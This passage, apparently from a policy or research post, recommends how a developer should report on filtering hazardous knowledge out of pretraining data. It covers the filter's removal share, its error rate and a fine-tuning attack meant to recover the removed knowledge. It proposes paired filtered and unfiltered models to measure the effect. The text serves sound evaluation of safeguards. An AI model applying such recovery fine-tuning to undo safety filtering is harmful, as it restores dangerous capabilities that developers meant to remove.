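A developer could make its results much more useful by stating what share of documents and tokens it removed, the filter's error rate on real web pages, and whether it applied the same filter to midtraining and post-training data. For the attack, it should report the number of tokens and training steps, the settings it tried, and the score at which it would have stopped the release. It should also report results with and without a browser, because filtering can only affect what the model knows on its own.

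None of this would isolate the filter's effect without an unfiltered model for comparison. The comparison could use smaller models than the one the developer releases. Pretraining two models the size of Deep Ignorance, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, would take about 31,000 chip-hours, or 1.5% of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b. The developer could give both the same post-training and then fine-tune both on the documents that the filter had removed. It could keep those documents private and publish only each model's score before and after this fine-tuning.

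The result might not hold at full size, because Rathi and Radford found that both a filter's effect and the relative effort needed to undo it change with model size. Repeating the comparison at two or three sizes would show whether this also applies to the developer's own filter.
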